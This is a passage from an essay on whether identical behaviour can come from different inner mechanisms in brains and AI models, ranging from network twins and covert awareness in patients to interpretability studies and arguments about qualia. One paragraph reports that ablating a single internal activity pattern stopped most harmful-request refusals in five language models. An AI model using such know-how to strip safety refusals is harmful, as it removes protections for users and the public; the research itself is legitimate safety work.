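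The outputs of the recurrent network and the chain match the input equally often. If a unit's reliability is how often it is right minus how often it is wrong, the recurrent network's units have reliabilities of 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. Over two steps, the starting settings of the other three units each enter the calculation twice and cancel out, but the input enters three times and so still affects the output. The reliabilities multiply, and 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 is about 0.155. In the chain, the signal passes through only two links of about 0.394 each, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also about 0.155. In both cases, the output matches the input about 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever state the rest of the network starts in.

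The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It shares the symbol φ with Zhao's score but is a different measure. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits. The chain has none, because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing.

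An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot distinguish the two networks with any number of trials, because every result is equally likely from either network. If the experimenter also records one interior unit halfway through, and the recurrent network is the real one, it takes about 17 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

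The figure of 17 rests on generous assumptions. The experimenter knows both networks completely, including the reliability of every unit, and has to decide only between those two. The experimenter can also set the starting states at will, and tries them equally often. A neuroscientist with an unknown circuit would be in a much worse position. The calculation does allow for a faulty sensor that inverts the reading on one trial in ten. But 17 is the number of trials at which the *average* evidence reaches 20 to 1, so an unlucky run would take longer. Those odds also assume that the experimenter began with no preference between the two networks.

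The outputs also match only at a delay of two steps. After one step, with the chain read at its second unit, the probabilities of an output can differ by as much as 0.477. After three steps, with the chain read at its fourth unit, they can differ by 0.074. A tester who varied the delay could tell this pair apart from its outputs alone, much as Townsend did by varying the task.

But he and his colleagues prove that every network of this kind has a feed-forward twin for any delay the tester chooses. The twin contains a copy of all the network's units for each time step, with each layer feeding the next. A twin of a four-unit network needs 12 units for a delay of two steps and 404 for a delay of a hundred. A lookup table for conversation soon becomes too large to fit in the universe, but this twin grows by only four units per step, so physical limits don't rule it out in the same way.

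### What it costs to establish a mechanism

The general result applies to any claim about a mechanism, such as that a network's integrated information exceeds some level. He and colleagues consider the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find the one hardest to distinguish from the real one. They call the average evidence each trial gives against this rival the information distance. If it is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is D, an experimenter who accepts a 5 per cent risk of error needs an average of at least ln 20 ÷ D trials, or about 3 ÷ D. Moore's theorem showed that some other machine might fit the results, and this result gives the minimum average number of trials needed to exclude such machines, within a stated range of possibilities.

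Recording from inside a network doesn't guarantee that an experimenter can tell how much integrated information it has. If one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings one step after the experimenter sets their states. The largest possible value for a network of that size is 1.21 bits, so such an experiment can leave almost the whole range possible. In simulations, recording three units after one step never revealed which of two conditions had more integrated information. Recording them after two steps, with enough data, revealed it in all 256 simulated experiments, because by then the unrecorded unit had affected the others.

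The same mathematics applies to trained networks. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of six digits, each 0 or 1, contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 networks answered correctly for all 64 possible sequences. To find out which internal units carried the answer, the researchers copied the activity of a few units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. In ten networks, copying two units produced the expected output more than 90 per cent of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four.

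They ran a similar test on language models, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John have gone to a shop and John hands somebody a drink, and the model should supply the name "Mary". They swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small needed three heads and five other models with the same architecture needed only two, although all six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate.

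The number of interventions needed to confirm such a finding depends mostly on how close the success rate is to the chosen threshold. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads worked 90.5 per cent of the time, barely above the required 90 per cent, and confirming that three were enough took a median of 93,916 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair worked 96.3 per cent of the time, and confirming that two were enough took 528. In live tests on seven newer models, the researchers predicted how many interventions each claim would need before testing it. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and for 89 per cent of those the number fell within the predicted range.

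Such tests can also reveal what a behaviour depends on. Five of the models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 interventions per model, He and colleagues found that removing a single pattern of internal activity would stop most of these refusals, which could not be inferred from the original refusal rates. When they removed it, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of the requests.

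The results on language models are good evidence that equal scores can come from different mechanisms. They are weaker evidence that matching behaviour as a whole can come from different mechanisms, because six models with nearly the same accuracy on one kind of sentence surely differ in other things they would write. The 30 small networks are better evidence for this second claim, since they agreed on every sequence they could receive, at least in their preferred answers.

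### Differences that no test of behaviour can reach

Machine C, the four-state parity machine, can help with the hardest cases. Suppose an engineer builds it from two switches, X and Y, both initially off. In one design, each "1" sets X to Y's previous setting and Y to the opposite of X's previous setting. In the other, each "1" flips Y, and also flips X if Y was on before the flip.

| Step | First design (X, Y) | Second design (X, Y) | Output |
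|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, off | off, off | Odd |
| 2 | off, on | off, on | Even |
| 3 | on, on | on, off | Odd |
| 4 | on, off | on, on | Even |

Both designs then return to the first row, so they cycle through four states and give the same outputs forever. But in the first design each switch depends on the other, while in the second Y does not depend on X. An observer might be unable to tell which design is in the box from any sequence of inputs, choice of delay or record of response times.

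In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) uses small networks to show that two systems can share their input-output behaviour, and even the way the whole system moves from state to state, while their parts affect one another differently. A researcher who watched a machine step through four states, labelled one to four, would have to look at its individual switches to learn its design. On integrated information theory, which Albantakis helped to develop, such differences can affect whether a system is conscious.

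It would be strange to think the difference matters for reporting parity. Both designs satisfy Block's definition, and neither has a better claim to be reporting parity. An internal-role functionalist about planning has to say which inner differences are irrelevant, like this one, and which matter, like the difference between working out a route and looking it up. The answer affects what a tester can do next. If a planner has to weigh the price of a journey separately from its length, an experimenter could make each comparison harder in turn and see whether the delays add up, as Townsend did with memory. If the theory requires only that one inner part depend on another, as with X and Y in the first design, the experimenter may have to examine the mechanism directly.

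## Cases in which behaviour and inner function come apart

An engineer can build two machines that compute parity in different ways but give the same output for every input. How often something similar happens with brains and trained AI models is an empirical question. Researchers have found patients who carry out a mental task without any visible sign of it, and AI models that reach correct answers by unexpected methods.

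### Patients who follow commands without moving

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes, sleep and wake, but never appear to respond to other people. Doctors diagnose this condition, the vegetative state, from behaviour at the bedside. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described one such patient, a 23-year-old woman, in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*. They asked her, in a brain scanner, to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, and after 30 seconds told her to relax. The tennis instruction produced activity in an area that helps prepare movements, and the house instruction produced activity in areas used for navigation. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, her activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy people and stopped when she was told to relax.

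The patient's brain activity was probably not a reflex set off by the word "tennis", because a reflex should die away within a few seconds and the activity lasted until the researchers told her to stop. The neurologist Lionel Naccache raised a better objection, which The Psychologist reported. He asked why, if she was conscious, she never moved on purpose, since her motor pathways were undamaged. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo and colleagues suggested an answer from another patient who responded only in the scanner. They found damage to fibres that connect the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the motor cortex.

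A follow-up study in 2010 found responses like the woman's in 4 of 23 patients diagnosed as vegetative. One patient in the study also correctly answered five of six yes-or-no questions about family by imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined records of 353 adults from six centres. Staff assessed each patient with a standard bedside scale, without knowing the results of the brain tests. Within a week of that assessment, each patient had a brain scan, an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of electrical activity through the scalp) or both, while hearing instructions such as to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on at least one brain test.

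The brain tests also missed many people. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, 69 (62 per cent) showed no response on the tests.

| Behaviour at the bedside | Patients | Responded on a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Followed commands or spoke intelligibly | 77 | 26 (34%) |
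| Used objects properly or answered simple questions | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Patients who could follow a command at the bedside passed the brain test hardly more often than patients who showed some awareness but could not follow one. Even healthy volunteers sometimes fail, with pass rates between 70 and 100 per cent in the small studies that the centres used to check their methods. Bodien and colleagues designed the analysis to make false alarms rare, even though this meant more misses. They also suspect that the brain tasks are harder, because the patient has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes, whereas a bedside command may need only one movement.

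If the tests missed covert followers as often as visible ones, and never gave a false alarm, the true number of covert followers would be about 156 of the 241. But results for individual patients call for caution, because scans and EEG barely agreed about who was responding. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Independent misses alone would probably not make agreement this low. If half the patients could follow commands, and each method independently detected 40 per cent of those with no false alarms, agreement would be about 0.25. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates or that the two methods measure different things. There may also be some false alarms, although they are unlikely to account for most of the 60.

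Like a totally paralysed person, these patients would score 0 on Zhao's φ for any function that requires understanding an instruction. So if something may be blocking a person's output, a low score is poor evidence that they lack the function. This counts against the claim that anything with the function will show it. It doesn't refute the converse claim, behavioural sufficiency, which concerns what follows from a match in behaviour. Block had already replaced dispositions with capacities in his improved behaviourism to allow for people who cannot move.

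The patients may be a harder case for Pelczar, who locates cognition in how the brain's motor neurons depend on its sensory neurons. His account works for someone with damaged nerves in the limbs, whose motor neurons still fire as a healthy person's would. But if the break is between the thalamus and the motor cortex, the signal never reaches the motor neurons, and their activity no longer depends in the usual way on what the patient hears. The patient apparently still understands. Pelczar could look for some faint dependence that remains, or he could move the boundary inwards, but then he would need a reason to stop at one place in the wiring rather than another.

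Anyone who makes only the evidential claim has an easier remedy, which is to add evidence from the brain. Palminteri and Wu discuss Putnam's perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it. They imagine a scientist who examines these people and reasonably but wrongly concludes that they feel none, then changes her mind when she returns and records their brain activity. The patient who answered questions did so through brain activity, which a scanner recorded.

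### Equal accuracy and different awareness

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can answer questions about things they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham note that some of these patients are right more than 80 per cent of the time while believing they are guessing (excerpted in Bownds, *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, 2006).

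In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham looked for a milder form of blindsight in healthy people. They briefly showed each person a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a second figure that fitted closely around the first. The mask makes the shape harder to identify. As the delay between the two increases, accuracy falls and then rises again, so a short delay and a longer one can give the same accuracy. After each trial, people said which shape it was and whether they had seen it or guessed. They identified the shape about equally well at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at the shorter delay they were more likely to say they had guessed. The mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active at the longer delay.

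A tester who recorded only accuracy would have found no difference between the two conditions. But people's answers to the second question are also behaviour, so the experiment shows that one behavioural measure can miss a difference that another detects. It gives no example of a difference in awareness that does not appear in behaviour.

When people identify a shape equally accurately in two conditions but report seeing it less often in one, the difference may not be due to awareness. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, point out that a shape and its mask blend into one image when shown 33 milliseconds apart. Four small black triangles appear in that image where the background shows through the mask, and people can work out the shape from their positions. At 100 milliseconds the two figures look separate, and people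 see the shape itself. People may therefore reach equally accurate answers in different ways, and be less willing to say "seen" when they inferred the shape from the triangles.

Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated the experiment with 30 people and found the same difference in reports. They then tested 22 others on a task without the extra cue, where people said whether a dot was missing from the left or the right of a small pattern. When two delays gave the same accuracy, people now said "seen" about equally often at both. In a third experiment, 11 people read a slightly different instruction, to press the "seen" button if they *thought* they saw the target. They answered "seen" considerably more often, but their accuracy did not change.

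Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, also found that the original effect vanished when they used measures unaffected by how readily someone says "seen". Lau himself later reached a similar result with Megan Peters. In *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, they had healthy people bet on their answers and found no sign of blindsight.

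The criticism is persuasive, but the experiment is still useful in a different way. The two delays probably show that the same score can come from two ways of reaching an answer, and psychologists discovered this by changing the pictures, without needing the brain scans.

### How a language model adds two numbers

Language models let researchers examine much more directly how an answer is produced. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the AI company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its outputs. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, and traced which features affected which others.

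Given 36 + 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digits and has in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would select the same answer.

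When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Presumably it learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

The right answer could not have revealed how the model added, and the model's explanation of its method was wrong. Errors might have been more informative. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, but can make this mistake only when there is something to carry. A bad estimate could make the model's answer ten too high or too low, even on a sum like 52 + 41, where nothing needs carrying. A behavioural tester would have to think of this possibility first and then wait for enough mistakes, so examining the network was a much better way to find out. However, the researchers say their technique gave a satisfying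 account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Input-output functionalists have a good reply to this case. A shopper who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 is still adding, even without carrying digits. Likewise, if the model gives correct answers across the range of possible sums, it realises addition in the mathematical sense, which is all these functionalists require.

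An internal-role functionalist can agree, for a different reason. The model has parts that do separate jobs and combine their results, unlike a table with one entry for every sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit features active where no sum was written down, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. One would expect this of a component that helps the model add, whatever the numbers represent.

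The model lacked an accurate account of its own method. Giving such an account is a separate function from adding, so φ could assign the model a high score for adding and a low one for describing how it adds. People would not get full marks for describing their own methods either, since participants in Sternberg's memory experiment seem to have checked a whole list of digits without realising it.

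The finding also applies to a model that answers immediately. If a newer model writes out the columns and carries before answering, its later output can depend on those steps, and the schoolbook description may then be true of it. Equally accurate models can still differ internally, as He and colleagues found with sentence completion.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

The reply that a different procedure is good enough is less convincing when someone had hoped that a system had learned a particular one. For example, Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbit by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. His account also covers falling apples and comets that pass close to a planet.

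Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the type used in language models on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The network then predicted the next positions extremely accurately in systems it had not been trained on. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet. A network that already based its predictions on forces should learn this quickly.

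The network did badly. The researchers also used a program to search for a simple formula that fit the forces the network had predicted. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula. Several large language models of the time, given examples of forces in a prompt, did not lead to the right law either.

The test that exposed this difference was behavioural but unusual, because the researchers judged the network by its outputs only after training it further. This is close to the transfer test that Zhao proposes. It also fits the idea of a disposition, since a system's dispositions include how it would respond to a little more training. A network could do poorly on the test because it represents forces in a form that this kind of training can't easily use, so poor results are evidence, but not proof, that the network hasn't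 learned Newtonian mechanics.

The network surely realises the function of predicting orbits, as Kepler did, but it doesn't appear to realise the function of working out motion from forces. Its predictions misled only someone who mistook the first function for the second. Konigsberg makes the same complaint about test scores in general.

More recent work suggests that the failure depended on how the researchers trained the network. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed a few features of the training. For example, they had the network predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the paths it learned from. Their network fitted ellipses, much as Kepler did, when it had a long record of past positions. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces.

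They looked inside to tell whether a network works from forces or extends an ellipse. A wider behavioural test might also distinguish the two. If another star passed through the system, a network that works from forces could in principle adjust its predictions, while one that extends an ellipse would predict wrongly.

### A model of human choices

Cognitive psychologists usually want to know how people reach their decisions, and they may not learn this from a model that predicts those decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, usually better than models psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. Binz and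 colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

Using only behavioural tests, critics soon found that Centaur behaved in ways people do not. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256, and that it would give reaction times of a millisecond, which no person could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some of the experiments with one to always answer "J". A system that understood the instruction would have done so, but Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions.

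The 2026 paper *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* goes further and tries to score how closely Centaur's workings resemble those of the human mind. It concentrates on one experiment, in which people choose between two rockets to reach one of two planets, and then between two aliens who may have treasure. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly.

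Suppose someone takes the first rocket, lands on the planet it reaches less often, and finds treasure. If they repeat rewarded choices, they will take the first rocket again, but if they plan, they will take the second, which is more likely to bring them back to that planet. Most people combine the two strategies to different degrees, and Centaur reproduces this variation.

Centaur scores 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure. The structural score depends on whether a system has features that psychologists attribute to people doing this task. Learning from each reward as it arrives and planning with the rockets' probabilities count for a third each. Keeping earlier choices in memory and having a limited memory count for a sixth each. Centaur gets credit only for keeping earlier choices in memory.

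The paper also tests whether newer general models can match Centaur without its special training. It scores each model by its average surprisal per human choice, and a lower score means better prediction. The last column below converts this score into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's choice.

| Predictor | Average surprise | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
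| Llama 4 Maverick, with reward information | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, with reward information | 0.55 | 58% |
| Specialised psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, from which Binz and colleagues made Centaur | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without current rewards | 0.669 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, without current rewards | 0.688 | 50% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.693 | 50% |

The newer models nearly equalled Centaur only when the researchers gave them a file listing which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial. The people in the experiment had to guess this from experience. Without the file, the newer models did little better than chance. The method of estimating the probabilities also differed from the one used for Centaur. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's success is easy to reproduce, but it shows how a model can match human choices using information that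 the people did not have.

Resemblance to brain activity can mislead in a similar way. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better after training. For comparison, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* had general models write a predicted level of activity for each of 14 brain regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human scans. However, the instructions included an example of such a pattern, and the model may mostly have repeated it. That could produce a high correlation because some regions are more active than others on nearly every trial. This test used a different measurement from Centaur's, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a good reason not to accept a high correlation as evidence of a shared mechanism.

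A functionalist can again say that Centaur realises a function by its own means, most clearly that of *predicting* what people choose. It is harder to say whether Centaur also decides as they do. Block raised a similar doubt about a robot that calculates what someone would say and then says it. But the digit test gives a simpler reason to deny that Centaur remembers as people do, because Centaur behaves differently from people when the list gets long.

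The structural score of 0.17 is less certain than it looks. Centaur gets no credit for planning because it produces each choice in a single pass through the network, without an explicit record of where the rockets tend to go. That judgement is based on the general design of such models, and nobody traced what happens during the pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers a sum in a single pass, and few people would have guessed from its design that it was estimating the total and working out the last digit at the same time.

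## Whether something real could leave no trace in behaviour

Tracing what happens inside Centaur as it makes a choice might change some people's minds about whether it plans. Zhao's reply to the weather-model objection includes a general argument that such a discovery could matter only if it also showed in behaviour. Zhao thinks that anyone who says an accurate model of a person can't be part of that person is assuming that real cognition contains a component that the model lacks and behaviour never shows.

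Zhao presents a dilemma about this supposed component:

- If behaviour never shows it, it can't play a functional role, so the function doesn't need it.
- If it does play a functional role, it must show in behaviour, and an AI system that keeps learning from the person will eventually learn it.

Critics must therefore name an observable property that distinguishes the AI system from a real part of the person's mind. Zhao calls the distinction "empirically empty" if they can't.

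### Two ways of being invisible

Part of a system can often affect other parts without making a difference to the system's behaviour, but both halves of the dilemma assume that this doesn't happen. Suppose an aircraft has three computers that each calculate the rudder angle, and the rudder follows the majority. If one computer fails, the aircraft flies exactly as before. The failed computer had been calculating angles and casting votes, so it had effects on other parts of the system, but the other two would have produced the same flight without it. A brain with a second pathway for some task could be similar.

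Zhao could reply that the third computer would affect behaviour if another one failed, and that behavioural sufficiency covers possible behaviour too. But a computer failure is a change to the system rather than an input to it. Someone who studies how a system behaves after losing a part is investigating its insides, and two systems that respond identically to every input may respond very differently to damage.

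The blogger julianrdcosta's *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* describes two chips that raise another difficulty. Both multiply single digits. One looks up each product in a 100-cell memory. The other shifts and adds, keeping a running total. The second chip needs this total, since scrambling it would produce wrong answers. Yet the first chip gives all the same answers without one.

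Removing the running total from its chip changes the answers, but comparing the two chips' answers doesn't show which one has it. The running total is therefore visible in behaviour in the first sense but not the second. Zhao needs the first sense to say that a component with a functional role must show in behaviour, and the second to say that a system that has learned the behaviour has learned the component. A learner could pick up the whole times table from the adding chip, and so learn what the running total helps to produce, without ever having a running total.

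This doesn't matter for multiplication, understood as a mapping. It matters for planning only if "planning" names a way of getting a result and not just the result. Pelczar's causal and evolutionary arguments also depended on that question. Zhao says a function is a matter of its "causal-functional role", but an internal-role functionalist can say the same and count the effects of inner states on one another as part of that role. Such a functionalist can also meet Zhao's demand for an observable property, because an engineer with a probe can observe a running total.

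### Experience without a function

A critic who cares about experience can accept the first half of the dilemma and deny that it matters. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity produces experience but that experience has no effects of its own. Albantakis mentions one source of this idea. If physical dynamics fully explain what a system does, consciousness may seem to have nothing left to explain. An epiphenomenalist can agree with Zhao that planning doesn't need experience and still insist that experience is real. Zhao claims only that cognitive functions can move into software, and accepts that readers who reject functionalism will reject the framework.

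The extreme case is the philosophical zombie, a creature that matches a normal person in function, or even in every physical detail, but has no experience. When it burns its hand, it pulls the hand away, swears and complains about the pain, but feels nothing. The philosopher Joseph Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, says the essence of zombie-style objections to functionalism is that such creatures seem "perfectly imaginable".

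Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, distinguishes two claims about functional zombies. The first is that they are logically possible, meaning that their description contains no contradiction. If so, having an experience can't simply *be* having a certain functional organisation. The second is that the laws of nature allow them, so that we could in principle build one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. As Chalmers points out, we can make sense of a world without relativity, but that doesn't show that Einstein was wrong about ours.

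Even the step from imaginable to logically possible is open to doubt. Someone who knows no chemistry can easily seem to imagine water without hydrogen, though there could be no such thing. A functionalist may think we make the same mistake about zombies. This is hard to settle because nobody has an account of experience that would show whether zombies are possible, as chemistry showed that water must contain hydrogen.

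### Whether we could know about such an experience

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that a state can't have the whole functional role of pain but lack its feel. Philosophers call such a hypothetical state ersatz pain. Pain makes people believe they are in pain, so ersatz pain would cause the same belief. The feel would then make no difference to what people believed about their own pain, and nobody could tell by introspection whether their pain was real. Shoemaker rejected this consequence because people do know when they are in pain.

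Block tried to rebut the argument, and Shoemaker defended it in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. The two multiplying chips suggest where the argument is weakest. The running total helps cause the adding chip's answers, even though the other chip gets the same answers without one. Similarly, the feel of a person's pain might cause their belief that they are in pain, even if something else would cause the same belief in a person with ersatz pain.

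Shoemaker could answer that the person still can't tell which state they are in. But we usually accept that people can know something despite that sort of risk. Someone who looks at a tomato in good light knows it is there, although a perfect hologram would have produced the same belief. The dispute is then about whether knowledge of one's own pain can be as fallible as knowledge of tomatoes. Many people think it can't, and Shoemaker's argument is strongest for them.

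An epiphenomenalist can't give this reply, because they hold that the feel of pain causes no beliefs. They need a way of knowing about experience that doesn't depend on its effects, and the usual suggestion is that having an experience is enough to justify believing in it. But a zombie would make all our claims about experience, for the same physical reasons. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and discusses it in his replies to Shoemaker and other critics in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*. It is uncomfortable to believe that people who say they are in pain would have said so even without the pain. Shoemaker's argument is therefore strongest against the idea of an experience with no effects, and much weaker against a component whose role in us something else could fill.

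### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable but argues that the laws of nature rule out functional zombies. He defends the principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, which he calls organisational invariance. A description of a system's organisation lists its components, their possible states, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. It must be fine-grained enough to determine the system's behavioural dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

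His arguments use a scenario in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Seth objected that no chip would respond exactly as a neuron does. If a complete silicon copy of someone had no experience, experience would have to disappear somewhere between the person and the copy. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off, which would be unlike any law of nature we know.

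If experience fades instead, someone halfway through the process could watch a basketball game and talk about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. They could complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. They would be attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they experience. Some patients who have gone blind also insist that they can see, but Chalmers argues that the cases differ because those patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, while this person's works perfectly.

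Searle suggested that such a person might know what was happening and want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to this new belief or to the person's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

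The second argument concerns a copy that has experiences of a different kind, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers divides the change from original to copy into ten steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must involve a noticeable change in experience. The two brains on either side of that step differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. A surgeon could therefore install the second brain's silicon version of those parts in the first brain as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. When someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple changes from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance". But the person's functional organisation never changes, so they notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He adds that if it could happen, it might be happening to all of us now, because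 the molecular details of our brains change constantly.

He admits that the argument doesn't exclude differences too small to notice, or changes at the edge of vision that the person isn't attending to. The replaced part also can't be too large. If it were half the brain, the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experiences of colour to compare.

Someone could try the experiment one day, though Chalmers sees no point in it because we already know that the subject would report a constant red. He still thinks the result would be hard to dispute as evidence. But it would surely be worthless as evidence, because the design guarantees that report whether or not the subject's experience of colour changes.

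Chalmers's argument depends on the principle that a rational, attentive person notices large changes in their own experience. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the signals that reach the front of the brain stay the same. This is a good objection, because our evidence for the principle comes from cases such as falling asleep, in which experience fades and the brain's functioning changes too. Chalmers himself points out that functioning changes in ordinary fading, to show that it is no precedent for the fading he finds implausible, in which functioning stays the same. But this also means that we have never observed how reliable introspection is when experience changes alone, if that ever happens.

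Even if the arguments succeed, experience could still depend on something that behaviour never shows. The principle covers only systems with the same inner organisation, so it doesn't apply to a lookup-table machine. Mogensen also notes, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can realise the right organisation.

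### Pelczar's version

Pelczar extends the argument to lookup tables. He imagines someone called Blocky whose brain is just like yours, except that a spreadsheet program replaces the visual cortex and sends the rest of the brain exactly what a natural cortex would send. A switch exchanges Blocky's spreadsheets for your natural cortex.

Pelczar claims that flipping the switch doesn't change Blocky's beliefs, because the input-output properties of Blocky's brain stay the same, so Blocky still believes that their visual experience is steady. He says a sane, sober person can't be wrong about that, and asks whether you are less certain that your own colours aren't dancing than that E = mc². He infers that Blocky's experience doesn't change either. But after the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so Blocky must have been seeing what you see all along. Pelczar extends this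 argument to other kinds of experience, and concludes that a machine made entirely of spreadsheets would have the experiences of the person it replaced.

Pelczar thinks his version has better support than Chalmers's original in one respect, because he gives causal and evolutionary arguments that beliefs are input-output properties, while Chalmers mostly asserts that there is no room for new beliefs.

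The claim about beliefs is less secure than the visual cortex example suggests. In that example, most of Blocky's brain is still natural, and a mainstream functionalist can say that Blocky's beliefs are located there and don't change. But to reach the machine made entirely of spreadsheets, Pelczar must also replace the parts with which Blocky forms beliefs. A mainstream functionalist will say that Blocky gradually loses beliefs as this happens, until there are none left that could be mistaken. Pelczar's conclusion about the complete machine therefore depends on the causal and evolutionary arguments, and someone unconvinced by them has little reason to accept it.

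### Nothing there to leave out

Illusionists remove the problem by denying that people have qualia, the felt qualities of experience. On their view, people firmly believe in qualia because the brain misrepresents some of its own states as having a private, indescribable feel. We would then be no different from zombies, which also lack qualia. Illusionists have to explain the illusion, but they don't have to explain how qualia could affect belief, or how anyone could know about qualia that had no effects.

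Illusionists assume that it can *seem* to someone that they are in pain without their feeling anything. Many philosophers find the view incredible for this reason. A straight stick can look bent in water, they argue, but if it feels to you as if you are in pain, then you are. Levine describes this as a point behind Saul Kripke's argument against materialism, that the usual distinction between how things appear and how they are doesn't apply to conscious states. Illusionists reply that the illusion also produces our confidence on this point. Neither side can refute the other without assuming its own account of what an appearance is.

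Even if illusionism were true, Zhao's dilemma would not fully succeed. The running total in the adding chip is not an illusion, and illusionists can disagree about whether planning requires a particular inner process.

### The unfolding argument

The remaining objection to an invisible component is that science could never detect it. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into the unfolding argument, aimed mainly at integrated information theory. On that theory, a network can be conscious only if its signals loop back, which rules out feed-forward networks, whose signals travel only one way. But a mathematician can "unfold" a looping network into a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs, much like the twin networks of He and colleagues. Scientists infer what a subject experiences from reports, which are outputs. The two networks would give the same reports, so no experiment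 that relies on reports could support the theory's claim that only one is conscious.

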